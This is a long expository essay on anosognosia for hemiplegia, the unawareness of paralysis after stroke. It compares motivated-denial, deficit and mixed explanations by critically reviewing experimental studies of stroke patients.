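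People with nerve injuries nearly always know that the limb isn't moving, though they may well deny other things, such as how long the paralysis will last or whether they will work again. Azouvi and Peskine also find no significant relationship between anosognosia and the severity of the movement loss. If anosognosia were a defence against disability, we might expect it to increase with the severity of the disability.

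Another objection is that anosognosia becomes less common in the months after a stroke. Vocat and colleagues screened 337 patients with right-sided strokes and selected 58 who had significant weakness of the left arm and were not too confused to assess. They found anosognosia in 32% within three days of the stroke, 18% about a week after it and 5% at six months. Pia and Berti think a defence would show the opposite pattern, because a psychological reaction needs time to become established.

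Ordinary denial is different. The man who had a heart attack after his ski trip denied it within hours and then gradually accepted it. A motivated account could explain stroke patients' recovery of awareness in the same way: they begin with a shock they cannot accept and gradually come to terms with it. But the brain recovers during the same weeks, so a falling rate of unawareness fits a cognitive deficit as well as a motivated denial.

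Vocat and colleagues obtained more useful evidence by looking at which other problems accompanied unawareness at each stage. In the first three days after the stroke, the best predictor was loss of proprioception, the sense of where a limb is and how it is moving. After a week, neglect and disorientation were better predictors. Scans linked lasting unawareness to damage in several further regions, including the amygdala, which is important in emotional responses. These are correlations, and people with larger strokes tend to have more of all these problems. Even so, a theory of defence alone gives no reason to expect loss of proprioception to be the best predictor at first and neglect to be a better one a week later. The amygdala finding leaves open a role for emotion, but damage there could just as easily reduce a patient's response to bad news as make the news harder to bear.

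### The missing personality

Weinstein and Kahn claimed that deniers had relied on denial before their illness, and this was the part of their theory that other researchers could most easily try to replicate. Azouvi and Peskine write that nobody has reproduced this finding. Vocat and colleagues cite three studies from the 1990s that found no distinctive personality, and their own tests found no relationship between anosognosia and optimism or mood.

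These negative results are weaker evidence than they seem. A study of 58 patients has a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.36 or higher, which is large for a link between a personality measure and a single behaviour, so it could easily miss a modest influence of personality. Optimism and mood are also poor substitutes for the sense that illness is shameful, which is what Weinstein and Kahn had in mind. And if a researcher measures optimism after a stroke, the stroke may already have changed it. The studies count against the idea that a particular kind of person develops anosognosia, but they don't rule out that personality affects how firmly, or for how long, a patient denies the paralysis.

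### Sims's reply to the critique

In 2017 Sims argued that the objections of Bisiach and Geminiani are compelling only against implausibly strong versions of the defensive theory. A defence theorist doesn't have to deny that brain damage helps to cause the condition. Many theories of delusion already propose two causes, one for where a strange idea comes from and another for why the person doesn't reject it. Researchers who favour deficit explanations have applied this approach to anosognosia, and Sims sees no reason why defence theorists shouldn't do the same.

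Suppose, for example, that a stroke destroys the signals that normally reveal that the left arm has not moved, and the patient's wish for a working body then helps preserve the belief that it did. On this theory, patients with nerve injuries should know they are paralysed, because their brains can still detect the failure to move. A patient could also deny the paralysis but admit to being blind, if the damage affected only the signals from the arm. Cold water could temporarily restore some of those signals and so cause a remission, whatever the patient wished.

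Sims is right that none of these findings refutes such a theory. But the damage alone explains each finding, so a theory with the same damage and no wish would make the same predictions. Showing that motive is compatible with the evidence is therefore only a first step, and supporters of a role for motive need other observations that damage alone explains badly.

Sims thinks the patients' attitudes are observations of this kind. Some patients are indifferent to the paralysis, although they may complain bitterly about something minor. Others hate the paralysed limb or insist that it belongs to a doctor or a relative. A loss of movement signals doesn't obviously explain why one patient is indifferent and another disgusted. Sims suggests that differences in what people believed and wanted before the stroke might explain it. This is reasonable, but other brain damage could also be responsible.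 Azouvi and Peskine cite work linking damage in the right posterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, both to anosognosia and to a disturbed sense of owning the limb.

The side difference is a weaker objection after Sims's reply, but a theory that includes brain damage still has to explain why damage on the right is more likely to cause unawareness. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* (2014), which replies to eight traditional arguments against defence, answers this one by proposing that the system that regulates emotion is in the right hemisphere. Researchers could test that proposal, since patients with damage to that system should also have trouble with unpleasant facts unrelated to the arm.

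The carotid injections remain the hardest evidence to explain on this version of the theory too. An injection on the right would suppress the proposed emotional system along with the rest of that hemisphere, so the theory can account for a high rate of denial. But it still has to explain why patients would be so distressed by paralysis in an arm that will work again in a few minutes.

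## Which deficits could make a person unaware of paralysis?

Most people whose arm is paralysed by a stroke know that it is, so a deficit account has to identify some further damage that keeps the others from finding out. These patients may be unable to feel the arm and fail to work out that it is paralysed, they may never form an intention to move it, or they may mistake the intention for a movement. One impairment may also give them a false impression of the arm while a second stops them correcting it.

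### A loss that has to be discovered

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine proposed that losing a sense doesn't feel like anything. When a stroke cuts off the signals from an arm, no new signal replaces them. The loss "must be discovered by a process of self observation and inference", in a phrase that Langer and Bogousslavsky quote. The patient has to notice that the arm stayed on the blanket or that a cup fell, remember such incidents, and conclude that the arm is paralysed. Someone who thinks clearly can do this quickly even if the arm is numb, but a patient with a numb arm who also reasons poorly may fail to do it and go on assuming that the arm still works.

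Vocat and colleagues' link between early unawareness and a lost sense of limb position fits this discovery theory. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019), a study of 29 unaware patients in a New York hospital, also fits it. Sensation was impaired in 93% of them, and 15 of the 22 whom the researchers saw again had become aware within a week, as might happen if they gradually discovered their paralysis. But the study had no comparison group of aware patients, and strokes large enough to paralyse an arm often impair sensation too, so the 93% may be only weak evidence that sensory loss contributes to unawareness.

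Other evidence goes against Levine's theory. *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986), by Bisiach and colleagues, examined 97 people with right-sided brain damage. It found unawareness of paralysis without the more elementary neurological disorders, and those disorders without unawareness. *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, a later experiment by Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues, included A.B., a 66-year-old patient who believed that the paralysed left hand could move. A.B. had normal touch and position sense and scored 29 out of 30 on a short test of general mental function. A defender of Levine could fairly reply that A.B. had mild neglect, which might have hidden the arm just as numbness would, and that such a short test can miss poor reasoning. But if any lapse of attention or reasoning is enough to explain unawareness, the theory can fit almost any patient.

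The theory also has trouble explaining patients who discover their paralysis and then become unaware of it again. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe N.S., a man of 27 who was still unaware more than a year after a severe head injury. When an examiner asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained to do it and said in apparent surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving". His awareness improved only temporarily. N.S. had made the observation that Levine's theory requires, so something else must have kept it from permanently changing his belief.

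### No intention, no surprise

Other theories start from how the brain controls movement. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will feel. A mechanism called a comparator checks the prediction against the signals from the arm. If the two differ enough, it produces an error signal, and the person notices that something has gone wrong.

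The neurologist Kenneth Heilman suggested in 1991 that in anosognosia the comparator works but has no mismatch to detect. In his feedforward theory, the patient forms no intention to move the left arm, so the brain predicts no movement, and an arm that lies still matches the prediction. Without an attempt to move, he wrote, "there will be no discord that leads to discovery".

Gold and colleagues (1994) tested whether a man with anosognosia was trying to move his affected hand. They recorded from the chest muscles, which normally contract on both sides when a person squeezes with either hand, and asked him and comparison participants to squeeze a grip-strength meter with each hand in turn. In the comparison participants, both chest muscles contracted every time, even when the hand was too weak to respond. In the man with anosognosia, both contracted when he squeezed with his good hand, but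 neither contracted when they asked him to squeeze with the affected one. Since his chest muscles worked, he seemed not to be trying to squeeze with that hand.

Berti and colleagues later objected that, according to the clinical description, the man could squeeze the meter with his affected hand. His paralysis was therefore incomplete, which made the diagnosis doubtful, and he must have been able to intend to squeeze at least some of the time. Motivated denial could also explain the result, since a person who would rather not find out that a hand is paralyzed might avoid trying to use it.

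Recordings from other patients, however, suggest that some intention to move remains. Hildebrandt and Zieger found muscle activity in the paralysed arm of a 59-year-old woman with anosognosia when she imagined or attempted movements. Berti and colleagues asked an unaware patient to reach with the left arm, and the left trapezius, a muscle between the neck and shoulder, became active, as it did in an aware patient and a healthy person. Piedimonte (2015) cautions that the undamaged hemisphere can drive shoulder muscles on its own side, so this activity may not come from the damaged hemisphere. Even so, some part of the brain was responding to the request, which would not happen if intention were completely absent.

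Heilman's theory predicts that trying to move should restore awareness. N.S. fits that prediction, and so do some of the people whom Adair and colleagues made temporarily unaware with a barbiturate injection. When the researchers asked four of them to move the paralysed arm, three became more aware of the weakness, and the fourth did so after also seeing that the arm had not moved. But the drug wears off within minutes, and an instruction to move an arm also draws attention to it, so trying to move may not have been what improved their awareness.

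*On-line anosognosia* (Shenker, Wylie and colleagues, 2004) offers a different kind of support, from a man with chorea, a disorder that causes involuntary jerking. He had no sensory deficit, yet he was unaware of his movements as they happened, though he noticed them on a delayed video. The paper attributes his unawareness to a feedforward fault. That explanation is an odd fit, because nobody intends the movements of chorea, and a working comparator should register a movement that the brain did not predict.

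The theory is least able to explain why some patients claim that they have just moved the paralyzed arm. If they never intended to move it, they might not notice that it stayed still, but they would have no reason to report a movement.

### An intention mistaken for a movement

The neuropsychologist Anna Berti and her colleagues proposed that the patient does form an intention to move, but the comparator fails. Healthy people rely heavily on prediction, and don't notice small differences between the movement they planned and the one they made as long as they reach the goal. If damage disables the comparator, a patient could miss even a complete failure to move, and would experience the planned movement as a real one. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert had suggested something similar in 2000, but thought the comparator might just lack information from the arm. Berti's group located the fault in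 the comparator itself because they had found damage in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare and monitor movements.

Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) tested whether intention produces the false claims of movement. Four unaware patients and four aware ones, all with paralysed left arms, watched a lifelike rubber hand that they took for their own. In some trials the researchers told the patient to move the hand, and in others they said an experimenter would move it, or led the patient to expect no movement. The researchers then asked whether the hand had moved. When it had stayed still, the unaware patients were more likely than the aware ones to say it had moved, but only if they had intended to move it themselves. In the other trials they could see that the hand was still, so neglect cannot easily explain the result.

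However, a motive could also explain this pattern of answers. A patient who has just tried to move the hand and says that it stayed still is admitting a failure, but a patient can say the same thing without admitting one if the experimenter was supposed to move it. Someone who wanted to avoid acknowledging the paralysis would therefore answer in the same way as someone with a broken comparator.

Garbarini and colleagues used a measure that patients are unlikely to adjust to suit themselves. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines become slightly oval. The researchers asked blindfolded participants to draw lines with the right hand and circles with the left. In all three patients with anosognosia, the lines became about as oval as in ten healthy people, although the patients' paralysed left hands never moved. In five patients who knew they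 were paralysed, the lines were unaffected. Imagining the circles had no effect in any group, so the unaware patients must have been planning a real movement.

This is strong evidence that these three people still planned the movement, but it supports only half of Berti's account, because it doesn't show whether they were unable to detect that the movement had failed. The planning could also be a result of the unawareness, since anyone who believes that an arm works, for whatever reason, will try to use it, while the aware patients may have given up trying. The anatomy is not decisive either. All three had damage to the insula, which Garbarini and colleagues include in the comparator's circuit, but only one had damage to the premotor cortex.

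Patients who are aware of their paralysis can still plan movements of the paralysed hand when a task calls for it. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis (2009) showed patients a two-coloured handle at various angles and asked which half the thumb of the paralysed hand would touch if they grasped it. They compared the answers with a mirror image of the good hand's actual grip. Eight unaware patients and ten aware ones both did well, with about 80% agreement. Since an intact plan doesn't prevent awareness, the account depends entirely on the damaged comparator to explain unawareness, and researchers have found that part much harder to test.

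If anosognosia were based on a false sense of movement, most patients should report one. In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, the examiner asked each of the 29 patients to grab his hand with their left hand, and then asked whether they had done it. Nine said yes, 13 said no, and seven gave no usable answer. Only three of the nine said they had felt the arm move, and one of those was unsure which day it had happened. When asked to lift both arms, 12 of 24 patients claimed the left one had moved, but they were not reliably the same patients who said they had grabbed the examiner's hand. Ten patients who had claimed a movement repeated the tasks on another day, and six of them changed their answer.

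Some of this is because the researchers included people who acknowledge a paralysis once an examiner demonstrates it, and such people might well say "no" after failing to grab a hand. But that doesn't explain the unstable claims or the lack of described sensations, so a mistaken sense of movement probably explains some patients' statements but not the whole condition.

### A false impression that goes uncorrected

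Even a vivid illusion of movement should not keep a person unaware of paralysis for long. The patient can still see the arm, falls when trying to walk, and hears from doctors and relatives that the arm is paralysed. In *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (2005), Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart argued that a separate impairment must stop the patient from correcting the mistake. *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* (2024) gives a more detailed version of the theory, in which damage to the motor system keeps patients from feeling that their attempts to move have failed, and perhaps even makes them feel a movement. A further impairment, possibly in memory, error detection or the control of thought, then keeps them from using the other evidence to reject their old belief that the arm works.

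A two-factor theory helps explain some patients whom the comparator account has trouble explaining. In the New York study, four of the 15 people who came to acknowledge their paralysis still claimed when tested that the arm had moved. On this theory, they still had the false impression of movement but had regained the ability to overrule it.

*Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) examined the failure of correction directly. Eleven unaware patients rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves. They tried for up to a minute, rated how well they had done, and then predicted how well they could do it now. They did one task with the objects to their left and another with the objects to their right. After trying, most recognised that they had failed, on both sides. Most kept their new predictions close to what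 they had just observed when the objects had been on the right, but most raised their predictions again when the objects had been on the left.

Kirsch and colleagues modelled the new prediction as the old one moved part of the way towards the patient's rating of the attempt:

new prediction = old prediction + *w* × (rating of attempt − old prediction)

The weight *w* is 1 for a patient with no neglect and gets smaller as neglect gets worse. Suppose a patient predicts 8 and then rates the attempt 2. With a weight of 1, the new prediction drops to 2, but with a weight of one quarter it drops only to 6.5. For tasks on the left, this model came closer to the patients' answers than one that based the weight on their stated confidence.

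The result separates noticing a failure from learning from it, as a two-factor theory requires. It is also hard to explain by motivation alone, because a wish to be well gives no obvious reason to learn from failure on one side of the table but not the other. But the evidence is weak, because the patients attempted only one task on each side and the difference between the sides barely reached statistical significance.

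It also does not identify the second impairment that Davies and colleagues had in mind. A general weakness of memory or reasoning should affect tasks on both sides equally. The unaware patients were also about as good as the 15 aware ones at repeating digits backwards, a common test of working memory. The theory has so many candidates for the second impairment that it is difficult to refute until its supporters say which one matters in which patients.

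### Excuses, relapses and misplaced feelings

Azouvi and Peskine write that awareness can come and go within a day, and that some patients admit the weakness while an examiner demonstrates it but deny it again a few minutes later. Poor memory could explain the relapse, but not why some patients' explanations, according to Langer and Bogousslavsky, may grow more entrenched and elaborate when challenged. A person who merely lacks information has no reason to resist it, although anyone who is sure of a fact may become more insistent when a stranger contradicts it.

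When asked why the arm didn't move, patients say that they are tired or not interested, or that they have a sprain. One proposal is that the left hemisphere invents a plausible story because it is cut off from accurate information in the damaged right hemisphere. That would explain why patients make excuses. The excuses also tend to be milder than the truth, which seems to suggest a motive. But an honest guess would usually be mild too, because for most of the patient's life, tiredness or a minor injury was a far likelier reason than a stroke for an arm to stay still.

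The patients' feelings are harder to explain by any of these deficits. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that people with anosognosia have a normal range of emotions but tend to direct them at things other than the paralysis. They rarely break down over it, as expected if they don't know about it. But ignorance doesn't explain the hatred of the limb that Sims pointed to, because someone who believes an arm works normally has no obvious reason to hate it.

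## Does awareness change with a patient's emotions or the way a question is put?

People with anosognosia rarely grieve over their paralysis, but some have done so briefly in psychotherapy. Kaplan-Solms and Solms (2000) described patients who were otherwise consistently unaware of their paralysis but could become aware of it for a while, and depressed, when the conversation turned to loss. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) notes that this happened particularly when the loss seemed unrelated to the disability. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* counts the effects of psychotherapy as evidence of a psychological defence.

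A deficit account can explain the same episodes. Many patients' awareness comes and goes anyway, so a therapist who spends hours with a patient will see some lucid moments, and is likely to remember those that followed talk of a death or a divorce. The awareness could also cause the sadness, since anyone who discovers that an arm is paralysed has reason to be sad. To find out whether low mood brings awareness, researchers would have to lower patients' mood on purpose and compare the effect with that of raising it.

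### Criticism and praise

Besharati and colleagues did this with 16 people who had left-sided paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke. Eight had anosognosia, and eight controls knew they were paralysed. They all took a standard word test that has nothing to do with movement. In the first part, they heard sentences with the last word missing and supplied the obvious word as fast as they could. In the harder second part, they had to supply a word unconnected to the sentence, such as "banana" for a sentence about London being very busy.

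After each answer in the easy part, the experimenter praised the patient with remarks such as "Excellent work". In the hard part, the experimenter made critical remarks such as "You are doing poorly so far". The researchers had chosen the remarks in advance, regardless of how the patient compared with other people who take the test. But patients did make more mistakes in the hard part, and none said afterwards that they had suspected anything.

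Immediately before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about their movements. For example, they had to say whether they had any weakness, or try to tie a knot and then say whether they had done it. Each answer scored 0 for awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness and 1 for unawareness, so totals ranged from 0 to 7. After the criticism, the unaware patients improved by 2.55 points on average, equivalent to two or three answers changing from a denial to an admission. The controls improved by 0.75 points. After praise, scores were slightly worse than before.

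Before the criticism, one woman had insisted, "I can move my arm, no problem", and said that she had just clapped her hands. Afterwards she said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." She was no longer sure that she could tie a knot, and when she tried, she saw that she couldn't. But when the researchers retested the patients one to three days later, their awareness was no better than before the experiment.

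This result is only weak evidence for the defensive theory, even though a change of feeling altered what the patients acknowledged, because the theory can explain either result. Besharati and colleagues argue that it could just as easily have predicted the opposite. If patients deny a paralysis to protect their self-esteem, several minutes of criticism should make them more defensive, and praise should make the truth easier to admit. A defence theorist can reply that sadness broke through the repression. But Weinstein and Kahn thought that these patients found weakness shameful, and the opposite result would have been the more natural prediction from that view.

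The experiment was small, and the researchers excluded one control whose awareness had changed unusually much, which left seven for the main comparison. The unaware group's larger gain is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the controls already acknowledged most of their disabilities and had little room to improve. The better evidence is that the same unaware patients improved after criticism but not after praise.

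In that comparison, praise always came before criticism because the standard test begins with the easy part. By the time they were criticised, the patients had already answered three rounds of questions about their movements and could have learned the expected answers. To prevent this, the researchers used four versions of the questionnaire. They also recruited two more unaware women, aged 82 and 90, and gave them the hard part first. Both improved after the criticism, by 5 and 3.5 points, so the order probably doesn't explain the effect.

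However, reversing the order did not separate the criticism from the difficulty of the task. The hard part requires people to hold back the first word that comes to mind. A patient who has just practised this may also be slower to give the habitual answer that the arm works. To exclude this possibility, the researchers needed to give some patients the hard part without criticism, but they had no neutral condition.

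Even if the criticism did increase awareness, a deficit account can explain this simply. Patients who are repeatedly told that their answers are wrong have reason to distrust their own judgement, and may look more carefully at the arm or give more weight to what the doctors have said. They might also become gloomier about all their abilities, which would have made them seem more aware because every question in the main experiment concerned movements that paralysis affects. The researchers asked one additional unaware patient about the quality of her drawings, which neglect had spoiled. Her awareness of that problem did not change, which is evidence against general gloom, though from only one patient.

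The experiment weakens one deficit explanation, that patients don't react to their paralysis because right-sided brain damage has removed their capacity for negative emotion. Both groups rated themselves less happy after criticism than after praise, with averages of 2.17 and 3.83 on a scale from 0 to 5. Besharati and colleagues propose instead that the patients have trouble connecting negative feelings with their own bodies, an idea that belongs to the mixed accounts.

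Fear may have a similar effect to criticism. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who say they can get up and walk, but when they face a flight of stairs, think it would be very difficult. Others say they could wash a spoon with both hands but would struggle with a butcher's knife. The danger is a reason for patients to be honest, because a false claim about the knife could end in injury. But it is also a reason to imagine the movement in detail, and so perhaps notice a problem they had overlooked. Some of the difference may be unrelated to paralysis, since a healthy person would also expect more trouble with the knife.

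### Asking how somebody else would manage

The wording of a question can affect a patient's answer even without any attempt to change their mood. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested 64 stroke patients with paralysis on one side. They asked each patient to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could do various tasks in their present state, compared with their normal ability. They then asked how well the examiner could do the same tasks "if I were in your present state". Some patients who overestimated their own ability gave realistic answers about the examiner.

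A patient who had no idea that anything was wrong should have given the examiner the highest rating, because "your present state" would have meant good health. The lower rating therefore suggests that patients had access to some information about their paralysis. The phrase can't have been the only clue, because both questions included it. Marcel and colleagues conclude that a person's awareness of a single fact can be split.

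On a motivated account, patients gave the lower rating because it is less painful to say that the examiner would fail. On a deficit account, patients use different information to answer the two questions. When asked about their own ability to tie a knot, they may rely on a lifetime's experience of tying knots, which does not reflect the effects of the stroke. They have no such memories to draw on for the examiner, so they have to work out the answer from what they know about their own situation, including that they are in hospital after a stroke. This would be a readout failure, in which patients have the information but do not use it to answer the usual question.

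Chance could also produce some of these cases. If patients' ratings vary from one minute to the next, some of those selected for overestimating themselves on the first question will give a lower rating on the next, whatever it is about. Researchers can check this by counting the patients who showed the reverse pattern, rating themselves realistically and the examiner too highly. If the wording matters, the reverse pattern should be less common than the original one.

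A change of perspective seems to help only some patients. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, asked 12 people with anosognosia whether they could get dressed, drive or hammer in a nail. They later asked the same questions about another paralysed patient, sitting in front of them in a wheelchair. Four were wrong only about themselves, but seven misjudged the other patient as well. Protecting one's own self-esteem doesn't require misjudging someone else, so a deficit in understanding paralysis explains these seven more easily. A defence theorist could reply that the wheelchair was itself a threatening reminder, but would then have to explain why four patients judged the other patient correctly.

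Marcel and colleagues also found that awareness could increase when they asked the question in an emotional, conspiratorial manner. This fits a motivated account well, because people admit things to a confidant that they would hide from an official. It would also fit the explanation that patients give routine answers to routine questions and think harder about unusual ones. Researchers could test between these explanations by asking an equally unusual question in a cold tone.

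Patients' answers also depend on what they are asked about. Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner (2005), in *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities in anosognosia*, report that more patients overestimate their ability to do two-handed tasks than deny the paralysis itself, and that the overestimation lasts longer. Perhaps the consequences of paralysis are more painful to face than the paralysis itself. But patients also have to work out the consequences for each task, and a person who reasons poorly could easily know that an arm is paralysed without realising that they can't tie a knot.

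In the 2004 study, men overestimated their ability to drive more often than women did, as we would expect if driving mattered more to their self-respect. This seems to be more direct evidence of a motive. But if the men had driven more, they would also have been more used to thinking of themselves as drivers, and a patient who relies on old beliefs would repeat that one most confidently. Men who have not had a stroke may also rate their driving more highly than women do. The finding would be stronger evidence about anosognosia if the difference between the sexes were larger in unaware patients than in aware ones, but Marcel and colleagues did not report that comparison.

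Some patients gave strange explanations of how they would manage the tasks. One said the arm had a cold, and another suggested using a robot. A person with a healthy arm would not need a robot's help, so Marcel and colleagues thought such answers implied some awareness. But they attributed the answers to a broader deficit connected with the right hemisphere, not to a wish to hide the truth.

### Slower responses to words about disability

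Patients can control what they say about an arm much more easily than they can control a delay of a fraction of a second. Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, measured how quickly patients responded to a target when distracting words appeared, some related to paralysis. The words about paralysis made aware patients respond faster but slowed those with anosognosia. Nardone and colleagues interpreted the slowing as a sign of hidden knowledge and noted that other researchers had described the same pattern as repression.

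In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) tested 14 patients, half of them unaware, on a task like the difficult part of Besharati's word test. The patients had to complete sentences with unrelated words. The sentences were about disability, other unpleasant subjects or neutral ones. Compared with the aware patients, the unaware ones were especially slow on the disability sentences, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of unpleasant subjects in general. When the unaware patients rated the same sentences on another occasion, they said the ones about disability had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven unaware patients showed this combination.

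These experiments make it unlikely that the patients had never registered anything about paralysis. But the words may have troubled them by recalling baffling arguments with doctors and relatives, who had been telling them for days or weeks that they were paralysed. Such a reminder could hold a patient's attention even if the patient sincerely believed that the arm worked. Aware patients would have had no such arguments. The experiments could exclude this explanation by including words that recall a dispute about something else in which the patient was right.

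Even if the patients had hidden knowledge of the paralysis, that wouldn't show they had repressed it. *Implicit Selective Attention*, a review of how the brain directs attention without awareness, attributes Nardone's result to associations the patients had recently learned in daily life. On this view, circuits deep in the brain automatically prioritized the disability words, without the patients wishing to avoid them. King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), a news release about the sentence experiment, quotes Fotopoulou as saying that the findings bear on how people can "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously" forget their failures. The slower responses may show that the patients stored something they didn't acknowledge, but they give no evidence that the forgetting had a purpose.

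Patients who deny their paralysis also sometimes act as if they know about it. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention some who avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. Moro and colleagues tested for this hidden awareness by asking their 12 patients to pick up a large, heavy object. Someone who expects to use both hands will take hold of the right side with the right hand, whereas someone who knows that only one hand works will grasp nearer the middle. Five of the 12 showed signs of hidden awareness.

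A deficit account can easily explain this result. After dropping a few trays, patients could learn where to put their right hand without being able to say why, as people learn to balance on a bicycle without being able to explain how. The brain scans support this separation between hidden and spoken awareness, though with very few patients. Those whose movements showed no hidden awareness tended to have damage in the white matter in front of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Patients who did not become more aware when they attempted an action tended to have damage in the cortex instead. We would have no reason to expect these different patterns of damage if a wish to avoid the truth were the only thing stopping patients from saying what they knew.

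### The patient who avoided the video

Doctors can also film a patient trying to move the paralysed arm and play back the recording. In several published cases this restored awareness immediately and permanently. *Knowing and not knowing* (Allum, Whittaker and Green, 2025) describes DT, a man in his fifties with severe left-sided weakness after a large haemorrhage in the right side of the brain. The video had a similarly dramatic effect on him, but afterwards he went back to his old beliefs. Gainotti adds that the discovery distressed DT extremely, and that after several rounds he tried to avoid further treatment. Gainotti takes this as support for a motivated account.

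A deficit account explains well why the video worked. Patients who are trying to move may mistake the intention for a movement, but they aren't trying to move while they watch a recording. They also see themselves from outside, as they would see another person. The relapse doesn't require a motive either, since it resembles those of patients who notice a failed movement and soon forget it or fail to learn from it.

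DT's avoidance is different because it does look like an attempt to escape a painful fact. If he had completely lost what the video taught him, his wish to avoid the next session is puzzling. He may have remembered that the sessions upset him but no longer believed what they had shown, since the feeling an event leaves can outlast a person's understanding of it. Most people would be reluctant to keep watching films of their own paralysis, so the reluctance is not in itself a sign of anosognosia. But by refusing the video, DT would lose the evidence that had corrected him, so a wish not to know could help prolong an unawareness that brain damage had caused.

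Other patients may avoid the subject less openly. Beccherle and colleagues suspect that some become sleepy or start to ramble because they sense that they cannot do what the examiner is about to ask. Tiredness, dehydration and low blood sugar have the same effects, so the researchers recommend keeping a daily record of how a patient reacts when the paralysis comes up. A patient who is alert at other times but repeatedly drifts off at that point is probably not just tired. But questions about the paralysis are also among the most demanding a patient has to answer, so a fair comparison would need equally difficult questions about a neutral subject.

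## How do mixed accounts combine brain damage with emotion and motive?

DT may have been unable to retain the fact that he was paralysed, and he may also have wanted to avoid it. Sims argued that a theory can include both causes, but a useful mixed account also has to explain how the damage and emotion interact. Researchers disagree about this. Some think patients feel more distress than they can manage, others think they feel too little doubt, and others think signals from the body are too uncertain to overturn old beliefs. Patients have a motive to avoid the truth only in the account based on distress.

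### Distress that the patient cannot manage

In *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, Oliver Turnbull, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and Mark Solms conclude that anosognosia involves psychological defence "amongst other things", at least in some patients. They think the stroke has damaged a system in the right hemisphere that regulates emotion. Turnbull and Salas (2021), in *The Neuropsychology of Emotion and Emotion Regulation*, describe how the defence would work. When everyday evidence forces the patient to face the paralysis, the patient feels a sadness that is hard to tolerate, and then represses the fact or explains it away. The defence is imperfect, so sadness sometimes breaks through and the patient's emotional state fluctuates.

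On this view the stroke leaves patients able to feel grief but less able to cope with it. Turnbull and Salas think that feelings arise mainly in the upper brain stem and that the cortex manages them. They reject an older theory, associated with the psychologist Richard Davidson, that damage to the right frontal lobe leaves patients with only positive emotions. That theory could explain why patients aren't upset about the arm, but not why they insist that it works. It also doesn't fit patients who hate the limb, or who are depressed while unaware of the paralysis.

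Repressing a fact and explaining it away are both ways of managing a feeling, so it is not obvious how a patient can still do either if the stroke has damaged the system that manages feelings. Turnbull and Salas treat emotion regulation as a set of separate skills, which include avoiding upsetting situations, directing attention and changing how one thinks about an event. After a stroke, a patient might therefore lose the ability to come to terms with bad news but keep the ability to turn away from it. This is reasonable, but to test it researchers would need to measure these skills separately in aware and unaware patients.

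The account can also explain the side difference only if this system is in the right hemisphere. The 2014 paper calls the system "well-established". Seven years later, Turnbull and Salas wrote that evidence from neurological patients was inconclusive about which hemisphere handles the various regulation strategies. They found only 41 articles from 1990 to 2016 that directly addressed emotion regulation after brain damage.

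### Too little doubt

In 2004 the neurologist Patrik Vuilleumier proposed nearly the reverse. As Besharati and colleagues summarise his view, patients have too little emotional drive to respond to errors and revise their beliefs. A healthy person who reaches for a cup and misses is surprised and looks to see what went wrong, but a patient who doesn't feel that surprise has no urge to look.

Vuilleumier divided judgements about one's own abilities into appreciation, belief and check. Appreciation is the direct experience of the arm, which numbness, neglect or a phantom sensation can distort. When that experience is unclear, patients have to rely on their lifelong belief that the arm works. Checking means testing that belief, for example by looking at the arm or trying to lift something.

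As in Levine's discovery theory, numbness or another fault in appreciation does not have to cause anosognosia, because the patient may still check the arm. But the mistake will last if the patient also holds the old belief too rigidly or never checks that belief. Patients could have different combinations of these faults, so Vuilleumier did not expect a single deficit to explain every case.

He compared anosognosia with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people may check a lock repeatedly because they can't get rid of a feeling of doubt. Patients with anosognosia would have the opposite problem: they lack the feeling that would lead them to find out, but have no wish to remain ignorant. This describes placid patients well, but it fits DT less well, because a man who felt no alarm about his arm would have little reason to avoid a film of it.

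Some evidence for rigid belief comes from a task unrelated to paralysis. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a 2013 experiment by Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier in which patients used clues to work out a target word. Those with anosognosia kept their wrong answers even when new clues contradicted them. A word puzzle poses little threat to self-respect, so a wish to avoid painful facts probably doesn't explain this result.

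However, the experiment does not show that the patients were rigid because they lacked a feeling of doubt, since a purely cognitive difficulty in revising beliefs would have the same result. A general lack of doubt also can't explain why a patient denies a paralysis but admits to being blind. To explain that, Vuilleumier needs the fault in appreciation, which can affect a single limb or sense. The 2013 paper likewise concluded that trouble adjusting beliefs contributes to anosognosia when the patient has also lost movement, limb sense or attention.

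### Old beliefs and imprecise signals

Fotopoulou has also developed a predictive account, in which the brain continually combines existing beliefs with sensory signals. How much a signal changes a belief depends on the precision of each. Precision is the inverse of uncertainty, so a vague signal does little to change a firm belief. According to Besharati and colleagues, damage to the insula and basal ganglia makes signals about the state of the body weak and imprecise, so the patient goes on believing what was true before the stroke.

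The simplest formula has the same form as the one that Kirsch and colleagues fitted to their patients' predictions, but the weight *w* now depends on the two precisions:

new belief = old belief + *w* × (signal − old belief)

*w* = precision of signal ÷ (precision of signal + precision of old belief)

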